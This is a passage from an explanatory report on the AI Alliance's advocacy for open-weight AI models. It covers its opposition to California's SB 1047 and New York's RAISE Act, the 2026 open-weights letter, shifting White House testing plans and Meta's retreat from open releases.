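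Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the open-source definition it used, so "open" meant little more than downloadable. Anthony Annunziata of IBM, then a leader of the Alliance, likewise said at the New York event that developers typically hide the training data for open-weight models, so the models aren't truly open.

This is awkward for the Alliance, which has used a looser standard in its lobbying. In its March 2025 comment, it declined to adopt a formal definition of open-source AI and used "open" for any model whose weights are public under a permissive licence. It therefore defends many models that its own leader thinks are not truly open. Its argument about competition still holds, because a start-up can build on weights alone. The claim that outsiders can scrutinise open models is only partly true, though they can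 check more than they could through a hosted service.

Full disclosure is possible. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model and released the weights, data and training code. In the United States, the research institute Ai2 recently released five small models with their code, logs and intermediate versions, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Public bodies and non-profits may find this easier than companies, which worry about copyright claims and helping competitors.

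### The Alliance in state and federal politics

The Alliance has opposed the main state bills on frontier models. California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Fortune (2024) reported that developers would have had to limit any significant risks they found in safety testing and build in a way to shut a model down. The Alliance called for a veto, arguing that the bill would burden open-source development and leave start-ups with less access to advanced models and more reliant on closed systems.

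Some open-source developers feared that the shutdown rule would put a kill switch in every model they downloaded. According to a California State Assembly document on the bill, the duty applied only to models a developer controlled. That limit addresses the fear of a kill switch, but a developer releasing an open model would still have had to assess what strangers might do with it.

The closed labs split over SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it and argued for federal action instead. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and told Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

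In New York, the Alliance's association opposed the RAISE Act in June 2025, five months before its later appeal to lawmakers. In a letter published by the AI Alliance (2025), it warned of "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models". The association argued that developers of open models can't foresee or prevent what other people do with them. It also objected that the bill measured danger by the computing power used in training, when smaller models were already competing with the largest. The objection about computing power is a good one, because efficiency has kept improving. The argument about foreseeing misuse is harder to reconcile with the Alliance's support for rules based on marginal risk, since somebody has to estimate that risk before release. The Alliance had asked for independent research, which would let someone other than the developer make the estimate. New York's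 governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an amended version of the bill in December 2025.

In a March 2025 comment to the federal government, the Alliance opposed export controls on open models and asked the government to tell its agencies not to prefer proprietary ones. It also endorsed a permanent National AI Research Resource, whose pilot supported the two Illinois professors' projects.

The association's campaign for 2026 and 2027 is more combative. The AI Alliance tells prospective members that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded," without naming that side, and warns that regulation could block open-source models. It plans a publicity campaign, published explainers, briefings for Congress and federal agencies, and a policy framework modelled on one that the US government wrote for internet commerce in the 1990s.

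### Washington in 2026

The federal debate centered on China. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this unsettled Silicon Valley and prompted the industry's campaign for open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that the open-weights letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, though the letter does not mention China.

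The first 25 or so signatories included IBM, Meta and Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which both offer mostly closed models, added their names over the following weekend. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The AI Alliance is not on the list, though its two founding companies are. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told his followers that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to Fortune (2026). A company like Google, which publishes some models and sells others, can support open weights without giving up its closed models.

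The administration's position changed quickly. In June, President Trump signed an order that let the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary testing that exempted American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, added that open models might lose the exemption if their capabilities rose sharply (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing after all (*White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, 2026).

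By mid-October the government had not banned Chinese open models or put their developers on its trade blacklist, according to Zhou, who expected narrower measures such as limits on government purchases. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if they apply at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Amodei would apply the controls to chips, which a government can stop at a border.

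### Meta and Illinois

Meta's practice has become less open since it co-founded the Alliance. Like Llama 2, Llama 4 had downloadable weights when Meta released it in April 2025, although its licence restricted use by the largest companies. That July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only through its own services and kept the weights private. Meta signed the open letter three months later.

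Meta had nobody on either board by November 2026, so it no longer appears to co-chair the Alliance, though the association's website still lists the company as a member.

The University of Illinois has taken no public position in any of these disputes. The Alliance signed its statements on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act in its own name, without listing member organisations. A footnote to its March 2025 comment says the content does not represent the views of any particular member. No university signed the 2026 letter.

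The closest thing to an Illinois view is in the Grainger College of Engineering's 2023 announcement, in which Deming Chen wanted regulation alongside open models and Paris Smaragdis wanted better protections. Neither professor endorsed the campaigns the Alliance later ran against specific bills, and their comments are about as consistent with Amodei's proposal for testing as with the Alliance's lobbying.
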